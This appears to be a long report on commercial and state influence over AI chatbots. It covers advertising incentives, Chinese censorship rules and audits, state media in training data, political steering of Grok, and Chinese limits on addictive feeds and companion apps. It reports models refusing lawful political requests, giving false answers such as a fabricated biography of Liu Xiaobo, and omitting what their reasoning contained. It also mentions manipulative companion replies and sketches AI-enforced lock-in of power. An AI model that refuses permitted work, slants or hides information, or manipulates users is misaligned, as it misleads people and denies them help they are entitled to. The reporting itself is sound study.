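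Training could also give a model a commercial preference without anyone at the company choosing it. Suppose engineers test two versions of a model, and users rate them equally. One version mentions products slightly more often, so more people click on the advertisements below its answers. If the company considers revenue when choosing between them, it will keep that version, and after twenty such decisions the model may be promoting products much more often. OpenAI's flattering update came about in a similar way, through changes that each looked good by the company's measures. To prevent this, a company would have to keep advertising results away from the people who train and select its models, which is a stricter rule than keeping advertisements in a separate box.

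Several things discourage companies from hiding advertising in an assistant's answers. Customers who discover it may switch to rivals without advertising. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) models a food court where restaurants pay to influence an assistant's suggestions, and finds that pushy recommendations can reduce user satisfaction by more than they benefit the advertiser. Concealment can also reduce sales. In the book experiment, the chatbot that hid its intentions sold a third less than the one that did not. American law forbids deceptive business practices, and regulators have long treated secret payment for an endorsement as deceptive. OpenAI has publicly promised that advertisers do not influence answers, which makes the company easier to sue if they ever do.

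These restraints work only if someone notices the commercial influence. An openly sponsored sentence would probably cause an outcry within days, as the flattery did, but a slight preference for one brand of vacuum cleaner could go unnoticed for years. Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits and a strict separation between recommendations and commercial goals. An auditor could ask an assistant the same thousand shopping questions before and after a large advertiser signs up, and compare how often it recommends that advertiser's products.

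## Ideological rules for Chinese AI models

The Chinese government publishes the political limits it sets for chatbots, and companies must show that their models respect them before launch. These limits are easier to identify than a suspected preference for a sponsor in an American assistant, which the developer denies. Supporters of an American lead usually have this kind of political control in mind when they warn about Chinese AI. Drexel describes a fear that Chinese systems will spread the norms of a government that suppresses dissent and treats individual autonomy as a problem, and notes that cheap Chinese models that follow party rules are already gaining users abroad. The fear has a solid basis, because Chinese models are measurably less truthful about Chinese politics. However, the effect is much weaker on other subjects, and American models are also subject to some political steering.

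### What the law requires

The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023 and are still in force. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that companies and universities use only internally. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, and democracy and freedom as the party understands them. The article also bans content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or social stability, or harms the nation's image.

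Many of the other provisions, such as those against discrimination and misuse of personal data, resemble European rules. The political clauses are different because they are vague and companies need clearance in advance. Article 17 requires any service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia.

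Regulators also check on companies after launch. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a campaign from April to July 2025 in which the Cyberspace Administration made companies change their models. The developer BaiChuan, for example, stopped using data sources that the regulator considered questionable. If a provider finds someone using its chatbot for illegal activity, Article 14 requires it to penalize that person, keep records, and report to the authorities. The penalties range from a warning to loss of the service.

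### Turning ideology into a test

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, turns phrases like "harming the nation's image" into numerical criteria that engineers can use to decide when a model is ready for release. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft it. It is formally a recommended standard, but one of its purposes is to support registration, so a company that ignores it takes a considerable risk.

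The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, ranging from inciting subversion to promoting violence or pornography. The rest concern discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, individual rights and unreliable advice. The table shows the main tests.

| What the company needs | Minimum size | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw out risky content | 2,000 | At least 90% of answers to a sample of 1,000 contain none of the 31 risks |
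| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | It refuses at least 95% of a sample of 300 |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | It refuses at most 5% of a sample of 300 |
| Banned keywords | 10,000 | The company updates the list at least weekly |
| Filtered training data | None set | At least 96% of 4,000 items pass a check by hand |

Companies must also sample each source of training data, such as a website, before they collect from it. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", they may not use the source. This rule could therefore exclude everything in a foreign newspaper that often criticizes the party, including its recipes and football reports.

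The standard limits how often a model can refuse to answer. A model that refused every question about politics would fail, because the questions it is expected to answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and heroic martyrs, and it may refuse no more than 15 in a sample of 300. Its answers must also avoid harming the national image. The easiest way to meet both requirements is to give the official account, so the standard probably encourages slanted answers as well as silence.

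It is less clear how strictly regulators apply these rules. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly.

### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, repeating each question 100 times. Many of the questions were based on events that censors had scrubbed from Chinese social media and on Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

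Some answers the Chinese models gave were worse than a refusal. One was that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range, at about 8 per cent.

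Regulation is the most likely cause of the difference in refusals, though Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved this. The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply weaker or more cautious about everything. ChatGLM refused least of the four and was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. But it was developed at a university, which could also explain why it refused less. Most of the models in the study date from 2023, and a current Chinese model might behave differently.

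Two later tests suggest that the problem has continued. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives. That ratio doesn't show how common the narratives were, since it could describe 4 per cent against 1 or 40 against 10. CAISI published the result alongside a statement from the commerce secretary celebrating American dominance.

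Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, found that five leading Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information 60 per cent of the time when asked about false claims that Beijing promotes. One of the claims was that Taiwan is part of China. This is as much a position in a political dispute as an error of fact, so the figure partly measures which side a chatbot's answers support.

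### Requests to organize

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 72 political requests, each written in three versions that differed only in their place names. One version was set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented country. All the requests concerned lawful, peaceful activity, such as asking for help with a statement criticizing a policy or with a public petition campaign about it.

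The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the city was Beijing than when it was Washington or the fictional city of Kingsport. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organize people than requests to express an opinion, even when the organizing was in support of the government. Researchers had earlier found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors left up a lot of harsh criticism but removed posts that could get people to organize.

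The models are less selective than those human censors. They also refused some requests that criticized the government but involved no organizing, even though they could tell criticism from organizing when the researchers asked them to classify requests. Liu and colleagues point out that a company has less to fear from blocking too much than from letting too much through, which risks punishment.

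The same study shows why overall refusal rates can be unreliable evidence. In a separate test, the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful requests. But about a quarter of the possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups would have produced a difference at least that large, and the difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The political requests were also for help with abuses such as rigging elections, which a well-designed model should refuse. The experiment with place names avoids both problems.

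### Reasoning that the answer leaves out

Users have more trouble noticing an omission in a model's answer than a refusal. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored elsewhere. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare its reasoning with its answers.

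Only 12 topics, or 1.9 per cent, produced an error or a blank reply. For another 72, about 11 per cent, the reasoning used key words from the question but the answer contained none of them. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

Qiu and colleagues then gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have written. R1's own answers used words such as "transparency", "oversight" and "participation" less often than V3's. On broad themes, they used more of the vocabulary of the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, such as "innovation" and "enhance". Counting words is crude, since an answer can discuss a protest without repeating its name. The comparison may also miss some of what R1 left out, because V3 probably has political restrictions of its own.

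The 1.9 per cent is far below the 36 per cent that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek at about the same time, probably mainly because Pan and Xu also counted polite refusals. Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks. They also asked for comments on broad topics, which are easier to answer harmlessly than a question about a named dissident.

### Other languages and downloaded models

Chinese models often answer more freely in other languages than in Chinese. In CAISI's *Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that answered factual questions properly in English refused or slanted their answers in Chinese. Pan and Xu found that language had a smaller effect, and that even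 in English the Chinese models refused far more often than the American ones.

*Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts on about 30 topics and found nearly the same refusals and official lines in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. The results may differ because a company can add filters to its chatbot that are not part of the underlying model.

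That possibility matters because many Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. People who run the weights on their own computers avoid the company's keyword filters but keep any restrictions the model learned. Liu and colleagues also found the extra caution about China in downloadable models, which suggests that some of it is in the weights. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, in *Guided Intelligence*, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official framing. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025, so many people outside China could encounter that framing in products that do not mention the model's origin.

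Still, skilled developers can remove at least some of the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a retrained version of R1 that discusses subjects the original avoided. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model that researchers trained from one of DeepSeek's. The DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. The new model answered that the evidence showed the state had held them in "internment-type facilities".

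The restrictions may also be easy to get around without retraining. Liu and colleagues automatically searched for rewordings that would get a refused request answered, and the strictest models were not the hardest to get around. A determined user can therefore often get an answer, but most people who are refused will probably ask about something else.

### State media in American training data

Chinese censorship also affects American companies' models. Free, plentiful text is valuable for training, and governments publish a great deal of it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large public training dataset for passages that matched news articles scripted or selected by the party. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64 per cent of those searched and about 41 times the number from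 Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24 per cent among documents that named political leaders or institutions. Only about an eighth of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other people had copied the text across the web.

To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers further trained Llama 2, a small model from Meta, on it. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained one answered no and cited the "people's democracy". Training on other Chinese news about the same events had a weaker effect.

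Nobody outside the companies can run that experiment on ChatGPT or Claude, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of the same influence by asking commercial models the same questions about China in Chinese and English. Human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable in 75 per cent of comparisons. Ordinary Chinese writers may also write more favourably about their government than English-speaking writers do, which could explain some of the gap. But the pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free.

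The influence is probably unintended, since the party wrote those articles for human readers. But it means an American lead would not by itself keep Chinese state views out of AI. A Chinese speaker in California who has never used DeepSeek may still get a milder account of the party than an English-speaking neighbour does.

### How the rules limit reflection

Feeds and companion apps compete for people's time, but people can still easily find the arguments against them. A teenager who scrolls Instagram for three hours a night can ask ChatGPT why the app is so hard to put down and get a reasonable answer. A Chinese student who asks a registered chatbot why Liu Xiaobo went to prison may get a refusal or a falsehood. The student can still think about the question, but without the relevant facts and arguments. Pan and Xu believe this does most harm to people who know little about politics, because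 those who ask about a banned subject to test the chatbot already know what it leaves out.

Slanted answers are closer than refusals to what Susser and colleagues call manipulation, because users are less likely to notice them. The rules also involve some coercion, since the Chinese standard tells providers to suspend service to users who repeatedly enter banned content. American companies also close accounts for misuse, but the content banned in China includes political content that harms the national image.

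The restrictions on organizing matter most for a society's collective reflection. People under a repressive government often hide their opinions, so someone who privately objects to a policy cannot tell how many others agree. A petition or public meeting would show them. A chatbot that helps people complain individually but will not help them act together keeps their doubts isolated. Supporters of an American lead in AI value moral changes, such as equal rights for women, that depended on people finding one another and campaigning together.

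None of these audits measured whether the chatbots changed what their users believed. The experiments on conspiracy theories showed that a chatbot can persuade people to believe or doubt them, so a slanted chatbot could probably persuade people too. But many Chinese users know that their government censors information, and may discount what a chatbot tells them about the government.

### What the rules leave alone

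Most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with the party. Qiu and colleagues found no missing answers on 22 topics in science and technology or 15 on the environment and rural life, even though Chinese authorities had censored articles on all of them. The answers on the environment, though, differed more from the model's reasoning. Under the national standard, models should also answer questions on gender, age, occupation and health. Much reflection is about everyday moral questions, such as whether to eat meat, forgive a brother or move an ageing parent into the flat, and someone in Chengdu can probably get as much help with these as someone in Chicago.

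The boundary is blurry, however. A question about sharing housework is safe, but one about a feminist group whose members the police have detained is not. DeepSeek even refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rocks bear slogans praising Mao Zedong.

People in China can also look elsewhere, for instance by using a virtual private network (VPN) to reach foreign websites. In the field experiment reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone had almost no effect, because the students rarely used it to read political news. When the researchers temporarily encouraged some of them to read foreign news, those students kept reading it afterwards, and their beliefs and political attitudes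 changed substantially.

The paper's subtitle, *1984 or Brave New World?*, is the contrast Postman drew, and the experiment's results support both sides of it. The censorship worked largely because students did not look for what it hid, and they did not look partly because they had never learned what they were missing. The results also give some grounds for hope, since a little encouragement had lasting effects.

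### Political pressure on American models

American companies do not need a licence for their chatbots' opinions, but politicians and owners have tried to influence those opinions. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only truth-seeking, ideologically neutral language models, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that the models should not favour. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. Google had paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people in 2024 after users published such pictures.

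The order is much narrower than the Chinese rules. It covers only what the government buys, and vendors can comply partly by disclosing the instructions they give their models. It also requires neutrality, which many people in any party would want. But the government is not being neutral when it singles out one set of ideas as dogma, and it decides for itself which models comply. A developer that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain a separate version for officials.

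Owners can change a model's answers faster than governments can, as xAI has shown. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. In July, Grok praised Hitler after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and the company apologized. That month Grok also named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and by the next day Grok was naming low birth rates instead, one of Musk's favourite causes. The New York Times recounted that exchange in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025) and found that xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the political questions it tested, although some had moved left.

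American models may also apply other governments' restrictions without being ordered to. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten commercial models from six companies, all but one of them American, to write political material such as critical flyers and poems. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers ran the tests from Australia and used the same prompts for five countries with restrictive speech laws and five with more permissive ones. The American models sometimes behaved as if the restrictive countries' laws applied to users elsewhere. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the board warns that applications built on such models could spread those restrictions around the world.

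American models are therefore politically steered too, but not all from one source. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found significant differences among the American models on progressive values. The Chinese models also differed, mainly between those intended for foreign users and those intended for domestic users. But an American who distrusts Grok can put the same question to Claude or ChatGPT, whereas one regulator oversees every public chatbot in China. That advantage depends on competition between several strong developers and on the government not using its contracts to make them all agree.

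## China's limits on addictive feeds, games and companion chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which enforces the political rules for chatbots, also orders companies not to make their products addictive. China has a large engagement industry of its own to regulate, so the familiar contrast between a market-driven America and an ideological China is misleading. Chinese law restricts habit-forming design more directly than American law does, but there is little good evidence that its limits work. The same regulations also require companies to promote official values.

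### Companies that sell attention in China

Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, shows each user an endless series of short videos chosen by a recommender system. Its owner, ByteDance, said in 2020 that more than 600 million people used it every day.

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, runs two companion apps, Xingye in China and Talkie abroad. It broke down their combined revenue in the prospectus for its share offering.

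| Source of revenue | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | None | $14.6 million | $11.2 million |
| Subscriptions | $0.6 million | $4.0 million | $6.6 million |
| Purchases inside the apps | $0.2 million | $0.9 million | $1.0 million |
| Total | $0.8 million | $19.5 million | $18.8 million |

Advertisers supplied three-quarters of the money in 2024 and 60 per cent in 2025, so MiniMax has the same reason to prolong conversations as an American company that sells advertising. The business brought in about $2 million a month in 2025, compared with up to $5.3 million for Character.AI. Much of that revenue probably came from abroad, since about 73 per cent of the company's total did. MiniMax's consumer products, which also include the video generator Hailuo, averaged 27.6 million monthly users in those nine months.

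As a group, these products cost more to run than they earned in 2024, but in the first nine months of 2025 they brought in about 5 per cent more than their direct costs, which are mostly computing. Character.AI never reached that point. Hailuo may account for much of this improvement, but long conversations with companions also seem to be getting closer to covering their costs. According to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the company built a separate language model, M2-her, for the two companion apps, and the model ranked first in a test of 100-turn conversations. Revenue from consumer products doubled to $42.6 million in the first half of 2026, which MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) attributes partly to "higher user engagement".

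Demand for this kind of product is strong in China. Huanqiu's *AI拟人化互动迎来新规范*, a Chinese news article on human-like AI, reports a Tencent Research Institute survey of 2,903 internet users aged 18 to 40. In the survey, 56 per cent said they would confide in AI when they had thoughts that were hard to tell another person, while 14 per cent said they would confide in a person. The question's wording makes choosing AI more likely, and Tencent sells a chatbot, but the figures still suggest that confiding in software has become ordinary.

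### An off switch and a duty to spread "positive energy"

China's rules for recommender systems, the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 8 forbids algorithms that harm users by "leading users to addiction or excessive consumption". Article 17 requires companies to let people switch off personalized recommendations and choose or delete the labels that an app uses to target them.

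Article 6 of the same rules requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy", the party's phrase for uplifting content that supports its aims. Article 11 specifies where such content should appear, including front pages, trending searches and pop-up windows.

Suppose Lin stays up too late watching videos about street food. She can delete "street food" from the interests her app has recorded, or turn off personalization, so that the company no longer picks videos by guessing what will hold her attention. Either way, the state will still influence what she sees, because the company has to give approved material prominence on its trending list.

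The switch also helps only people who use it, and most Chinese users probably keep the default, as most participants in the experiment on X's feed had done.

The ban on addictive design is harder to enforce than the requirement to offer an off switch. The rules do not define addiction, and an inspector who looked only at viewing times could not tell a valued feed from a habit-forming one. The company in Kleinberg and colleagues' model has the same problem. The fine for a serious breach is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), which is trivial for ByteDance. However, regulators can also order a service to stop updating its content for a time, and a video feed without new videos would quickly lose its audience.

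### Rules for companion chatbots

On 27 December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and interacts with people emotionally. It issued the final version jointly with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July.

In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Singer and Sheehan (2026) thought the draft's definition could cover almost every public chatbot. They also predicted that the regulator would soften the draft's strict limits on training models with users' conversations. The final rules, as the law firm Latham & Watkins describes them in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), have a narrower definition and narrower limits on training.

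| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | AI that simulates human personality and interacts emotionally with users | Only services that offer continuing emotional interaction, which excludes customer service, question answering, and tools for work, education and research |
| Training on users' chats | Requires each user's separate consent | Requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
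| A user who raises suicide or self-harm | A human must take over the conversation | The company must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Children | A guardian must approve the use of companionship services | Nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner or relative, and a guardian must approve other human-like services for children under 14 |

Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, had criticized the requirement for a human to take over. Singer and Sheehan report his warning that a crisis could get worse if a stranger suddenly joined a conversation the user believed was private.

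For adults, the most important provisions concern design. Companies may not cater excessively to users, make them emotionally dependent, or manipulate their emotions to push them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. In effect, Chinese law now forbids severe sycophancy in companion chatbots. Companies must also let users leave easily and may not prolong a conversation to stop them. That would outlaw many of the guilt-inducing replies that companion apps commonly give when users say goodbye, which California's law still allows.

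If a user shows signs of dependence, the company must display a message that the content comes from AI. It must also display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins describes this reminder as applying only to users who show signs of dependence, whereas Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes it as applying to any session longer than two hours. In either case, an adult can dismiss the message and keep using the chatbot.

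To recognize dependence, however, a company has to monitor how its users feel. It must also collect each user's age and an emergency contact, and keep the logs the law requires. The earlier rules for generative AI still apply, including the duty to report illegal activity to the authorities. If a user vents anger at a local official to a companion chatbot, the company therefore has to watch for signs of distress and may also have to report what the user says.

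The rules for companions also include the usual political bans. The article that forbids emotional manipulation also forbids content that violates core socialist values, harms the nation's honour or promotes "historical nihilism", the party's term for challenges to its account of history. These bans can affect private reflection. A cautious company may train its companion to change the subject when a man tries to understand his own family by talking about how his grandfather starved after the Great Leap Forward.

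### Early effects and Chinese criticism

A companion app must pass a safety assessment before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and app stores must check that it has. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone has been harmed. The more serious penalty is losing the Chinese market, because regulators can stop a company from registering new users or close the service.

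Xinhua reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had announced shortly before the rules took effect that they were suspending the AI agent features of their chatbots, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao. Xinhua did not give their reasons. Agents in Chinese chatbots are often characters that users have created, so the companies may have preferred to remove them rather than go through an assessment. Removing them would protect people who were becoming dependent on them, but the many others who used them just for fun would lose them too.

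Xinhua, a state news agency, quoted only scholars who supported the rules. One of them, Chen Liang, a law dean in Chongqing, expects companies to move from maximizing engagement towards healthier products. Other Chinese scholars have criticized the rules in print. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article on more precise regulation of these services, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that the rules define key terms loosely and leave it unclear which companies they bind. They also think the test for who is vulnerable is too simple and should take people's mental state into account. The special protections go to children and the elderly, so a cheerful 17-year-old gets more protection than a severely depressed man of 40.

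Their criticism is technical, and they want better regulation rather than less. They also point out that the government encourages the industry. A 2025 policy from the State Council, China's cabinet, calls for faster development of AI applications, including ones for companionship. The state wants companion AI to succeed commercially without people depending on it too much, and these aims will sometimes conflict.

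### What happened when China limited gaming

China restricted children's gaming long before it regulated companion chatbots, so games provide better evidence on whether such limits work. From November 2019, companies had to limit players under 18 to an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays, and lock them out between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government tightened the limit, allowing them to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

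Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, tested the 2019 limits with records from Unity, which makes software for building games. The records covered about seven billion hours of play in China over 22 weeks, half before the limits and half after. The researchers counted an account as a heavy player in any week when it logged more than four hours a day on six days, which is more than the new limits allowed any child. They repeated the comparison for 2021.

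| Measure | Before the 2019 limits | After | Before the 2021 limits | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts playing heavily in a given week | 0.77% | 0.88% | 0.44% | 0.59% |
| Average play per account per week | 1.64 hours | 1.76 hours | 1.29 hours | 1.51 hours |

Heavy play rose slightly on both occasions. The 2019 increase was well below the threshold Zendle and colleagues had set in advance for a meaningful change, and heavy play rose more in Belgium, Sweden and several other countries over the same weeks, so the researchers do not conclude that the 2019 limits backfired. They also followed 10,000 individual accounts through the 2019 change and found no fall in heavy play.

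The main weakness of the study is that the records do not include players' ages. Tencent, the largest Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4 per cent of playing time on its games in China in September 2020. If the same share of heavy accounts belonged to minors before the 2019 limits, and the limits had stopped every one of them, the proportion of heavy accounts would have become:

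0.77% × (1 − 0.064) = 0.72%

Heavy play varied from week to week by several times that much, so the data might not have shown an effect even if the limits had worked completely on children. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that more play by adults could have hidden a fall among children, but they still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Their study is good evidence that heavy gaming as a whole did not fall, but much weaker evidence about heavy gaming by children.

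The limits could have failed because children played on a parent's account, which would leave the total unchanged. Small developers, whose games supply most of the Unity data, may also not have checked players' ages.

Industry figures look much better. Tencent reported that minors' share of playing time on its Chinese games had dropped to 0.7 per cent by September 2021, the first month of the stricter limits. In November 2022 China's games industry association said that gaming addiction among minors was basically solved and that more than 75 per cent of minors played for less than three hours a week. But the association had an incentive to tell the government that its policy had worked, and Tencent's figures count children who play on adults' accounts as adults. Large companies probably did cut play on accounts registered to children, but it is uncertain how much less children played in total.

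The same difficulty affects youth modes, which are versions of apps with restrictions for children. Since September 2021, Douyin has limited users registered as under 14 to 40 minutes a day. That limit is far stricter than the roughly three hours a day that a New Mexico judge ordered for teenagers on Meta's apps, but children can avoid it by using a parent's phone.

Some researchers doubt that uniform limits are a good idea, even when they work. *How much gaming is too much?*, a study of gaming and psychological distress, found that up to 26 hours a week did not seem to be a problem for most players. It recommends that families set limits to suit the person, and suggests that notifying players of how long they have played may also help. It argues that collective restrictions like China's may do more harm than good, partly because they reduce players' autonomy and encourage them to break the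 law.

### Protecting choices or replacing them

The case for the Chinese approach is stronger than many supporters of an American lead would expect, because its rules deal with things that American users complain about. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment wanted help limiting their phone use. An off switch or an easy exit offers adults that kind of help while leaving the decision to them, which supports what Susser and colleagues call competency.

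A national rule can also solve collective problems like that of the students who wanted everyone off TikTok. A child who gives up a popular game alone may lose touch with friends who still play it. A rule for the whole industry also avoids the unfairness to Meta that worried the New Mexico judge.

On the other reading, the state has merely replaced the companies' influence with its own. This is clearly true of the duty to spread positive energy and the ban on historical nihilism, since neither helps people act on their own values and users cannot switch them off. It is much less true of the two-hour reminder, which has no political content. The limits on gaming fall in between. They override what children want, but parents and schools everywhere do that, and American courts have begun to as well.

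A free society could adopt China's rules that let users turn off personalized recommendations and that ban chatbots from manipulating users who try to leave, without accepting Chinese censorship. The European Union's Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling, but it does not require them to promote "positive energy". In China, however, the same regulator enforces both the protective and the ideological rules, and it could use its powers over vaguely defined harms such as addiction for political ends.

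The larger difference may be who can get the rules changed. American parents sued Character.AI, and state governments joined them. Chinese officials invited public comments on their draft and scholars criticized the result, but the main changes reduced the burden on companies. Singer and Sheehan had expected this, because strict limits on training data would have damaged China's competitiveness in AI. Commercial pressure weakens protections in China too, and people there who want stronger ones have less freedom to campaign for them.

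The rules for companion chatbots also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they cover Xingye but almost certainly not Talkie. A 15-year-old in Ohio can therefore use a Chinese company's product without the safeguards Chinese law gives a 15-year-old in Shanghai. If China led the transition to transformative AI, people in other countries might get Chinese products designed for engagement without the limits that apply in China.

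## Whether commercial or state influence could become permanent

People can still undo almost all the influence that today's feeds and chatbots have on them. A 15-year-old in Ohio can delete a Chinese companion app, Congress could regulate it, and a later Chinese government could let chatbots discuss Liu Xiaobo. Anyone who thinks American or Chinese AI could permanently damage human values has to explain why people would lose the ability to undo its influence. An ideological state has a more direct route to permanent influence, because it has a doctrine to preserve and police to enforce it. Commercial AI seems more likely to slow changes in values than to stop them, unless someone makes what it favours permanent.

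### How a society's values could stop changing

Many rulers have tried to make their values permanent. They failed because they died, could not choose what the next generation believed, and faced revolts and foreign rivals. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that advanced AI could remove these obstacles. He builds on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who count a society as locked in even if its values keep changing within a narrow range.

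The mechanism he describes in most detail is a constitution that AI enforces. A government with no serious rival could set one up in four steps.

1. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to aim at enforcing it.
2. It puts that system in charge of the army and police, or builds every military and police machine to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the system in many places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
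4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that later versions have kept the same aim while learning new things.

MacAskill compares the last step to settling a constitutional dispute by conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. The scheme requires engineers to give an AI system a precise and lasting goal, which they cannot yet do reliably.

Commercial or state influence could also become permanent through the design of minds. Most future minds will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose what those systems want. A dictator whose subjects support the regime by design would not need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, a society's norms could become fixed. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may work in a similar way. If so, a society that designs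 all its newcomers to share its present norms would lose one of the main causes of moral change.

People may also learn to edit their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot could choose to become permanently certain of their faith, and social pressure might push ordinary people to make their disgust at an unpopular opinion permanent. The same people could hold power indefinitely if they lived much longer or existed as digital copies. They would also face fewer threats to their power if one country dominated the world or if there were few important inventions left to make.

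A government would not need all these tools at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use the 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose that the leaders have a 10 per cent risk of losing power in the first period and manage to halve the risk in each period after that:

Chance of lasting = 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

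If leaders' risk of losing power stayed at 10 per cent in each period, their chance of surviving ten periods would be about 35 per cent (0.90¹⁰), and it would keep falling. The argument therefore depends on leaders getting steadily better at holding power. MacAskill's historical examples show that rulers want this, but not that they achieve it. One of his examples, the Khmer Rouge, lost Cambodia's capital to an invading army within four years of taking power. This is weak evidence either way, because a government that dominated the world would not have to fear invasion.

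Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case for it is thin. Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this may be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of the series and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### A state with an ideology and a market with none

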